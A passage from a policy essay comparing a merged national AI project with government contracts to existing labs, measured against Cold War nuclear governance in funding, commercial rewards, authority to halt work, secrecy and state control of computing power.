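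Whether a government project would restore the Cold War structure depends on its design. The table compares Aschenbrenner's merged project, which is closest to the original Manhattan Project, and the Commission's program of contracts with existing labs.

| Point of comparison | Merged national project | Contracts with existing labs |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Restored | Partly restored |
| Rewards | Not restored | Not restored |
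| Authority to stop | Restored | Not restored |
| Staff and secrets | Partly restored | Partly restored |
| State control | Partly restored | Not restored |

With a merged project, Congress would again decide how much to spend on the race. The companies that built the project's data centres would have the same reason as Rockwell to spread the work across many states, which could make the project hard to cancel. Under the contracts, the labs would still depend mainly on investors and customers for money.

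The rewards would differ from those of the Cold War because AI has many civilian uses. Only a government could buy a hydrogen bomb, but the companies in Aschenbrenner's project would expect to sell versions of its AI once the danger had passed. CAFE, a legal-affairs site, draws a similar contrast between the bomb, which the government owned, and the Genesis Mission, whose private partners have yet to settle the commercial terms. A government could forbid civilian sales, but that would deprive the public of most of the benefits.

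A president could halt a merged project with one order, and could offer to do so if China halted its own, as Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same. An order to several companies would have less effect, since they could challenge it in court. Under the contracts, the president could stop paying for the work, but the labs could continue with private money.

Both plans would bring back security clearances for at least some staff, and a merged project could also bring back guarded sites. But the government could not draft researchers in peacetime without a new law, and anyone who disliked the rules could resign and perhaps work abroad.

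The government controlled nuclear weapons through its monopoly on fissile material, and the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much computing power to a national project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The government would not have to nationalise the labs, although lawyers disagree about whether courts would allow this use of the Act. Even then, its control would be less complete than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because companies around the world already own advanced chips and anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public.
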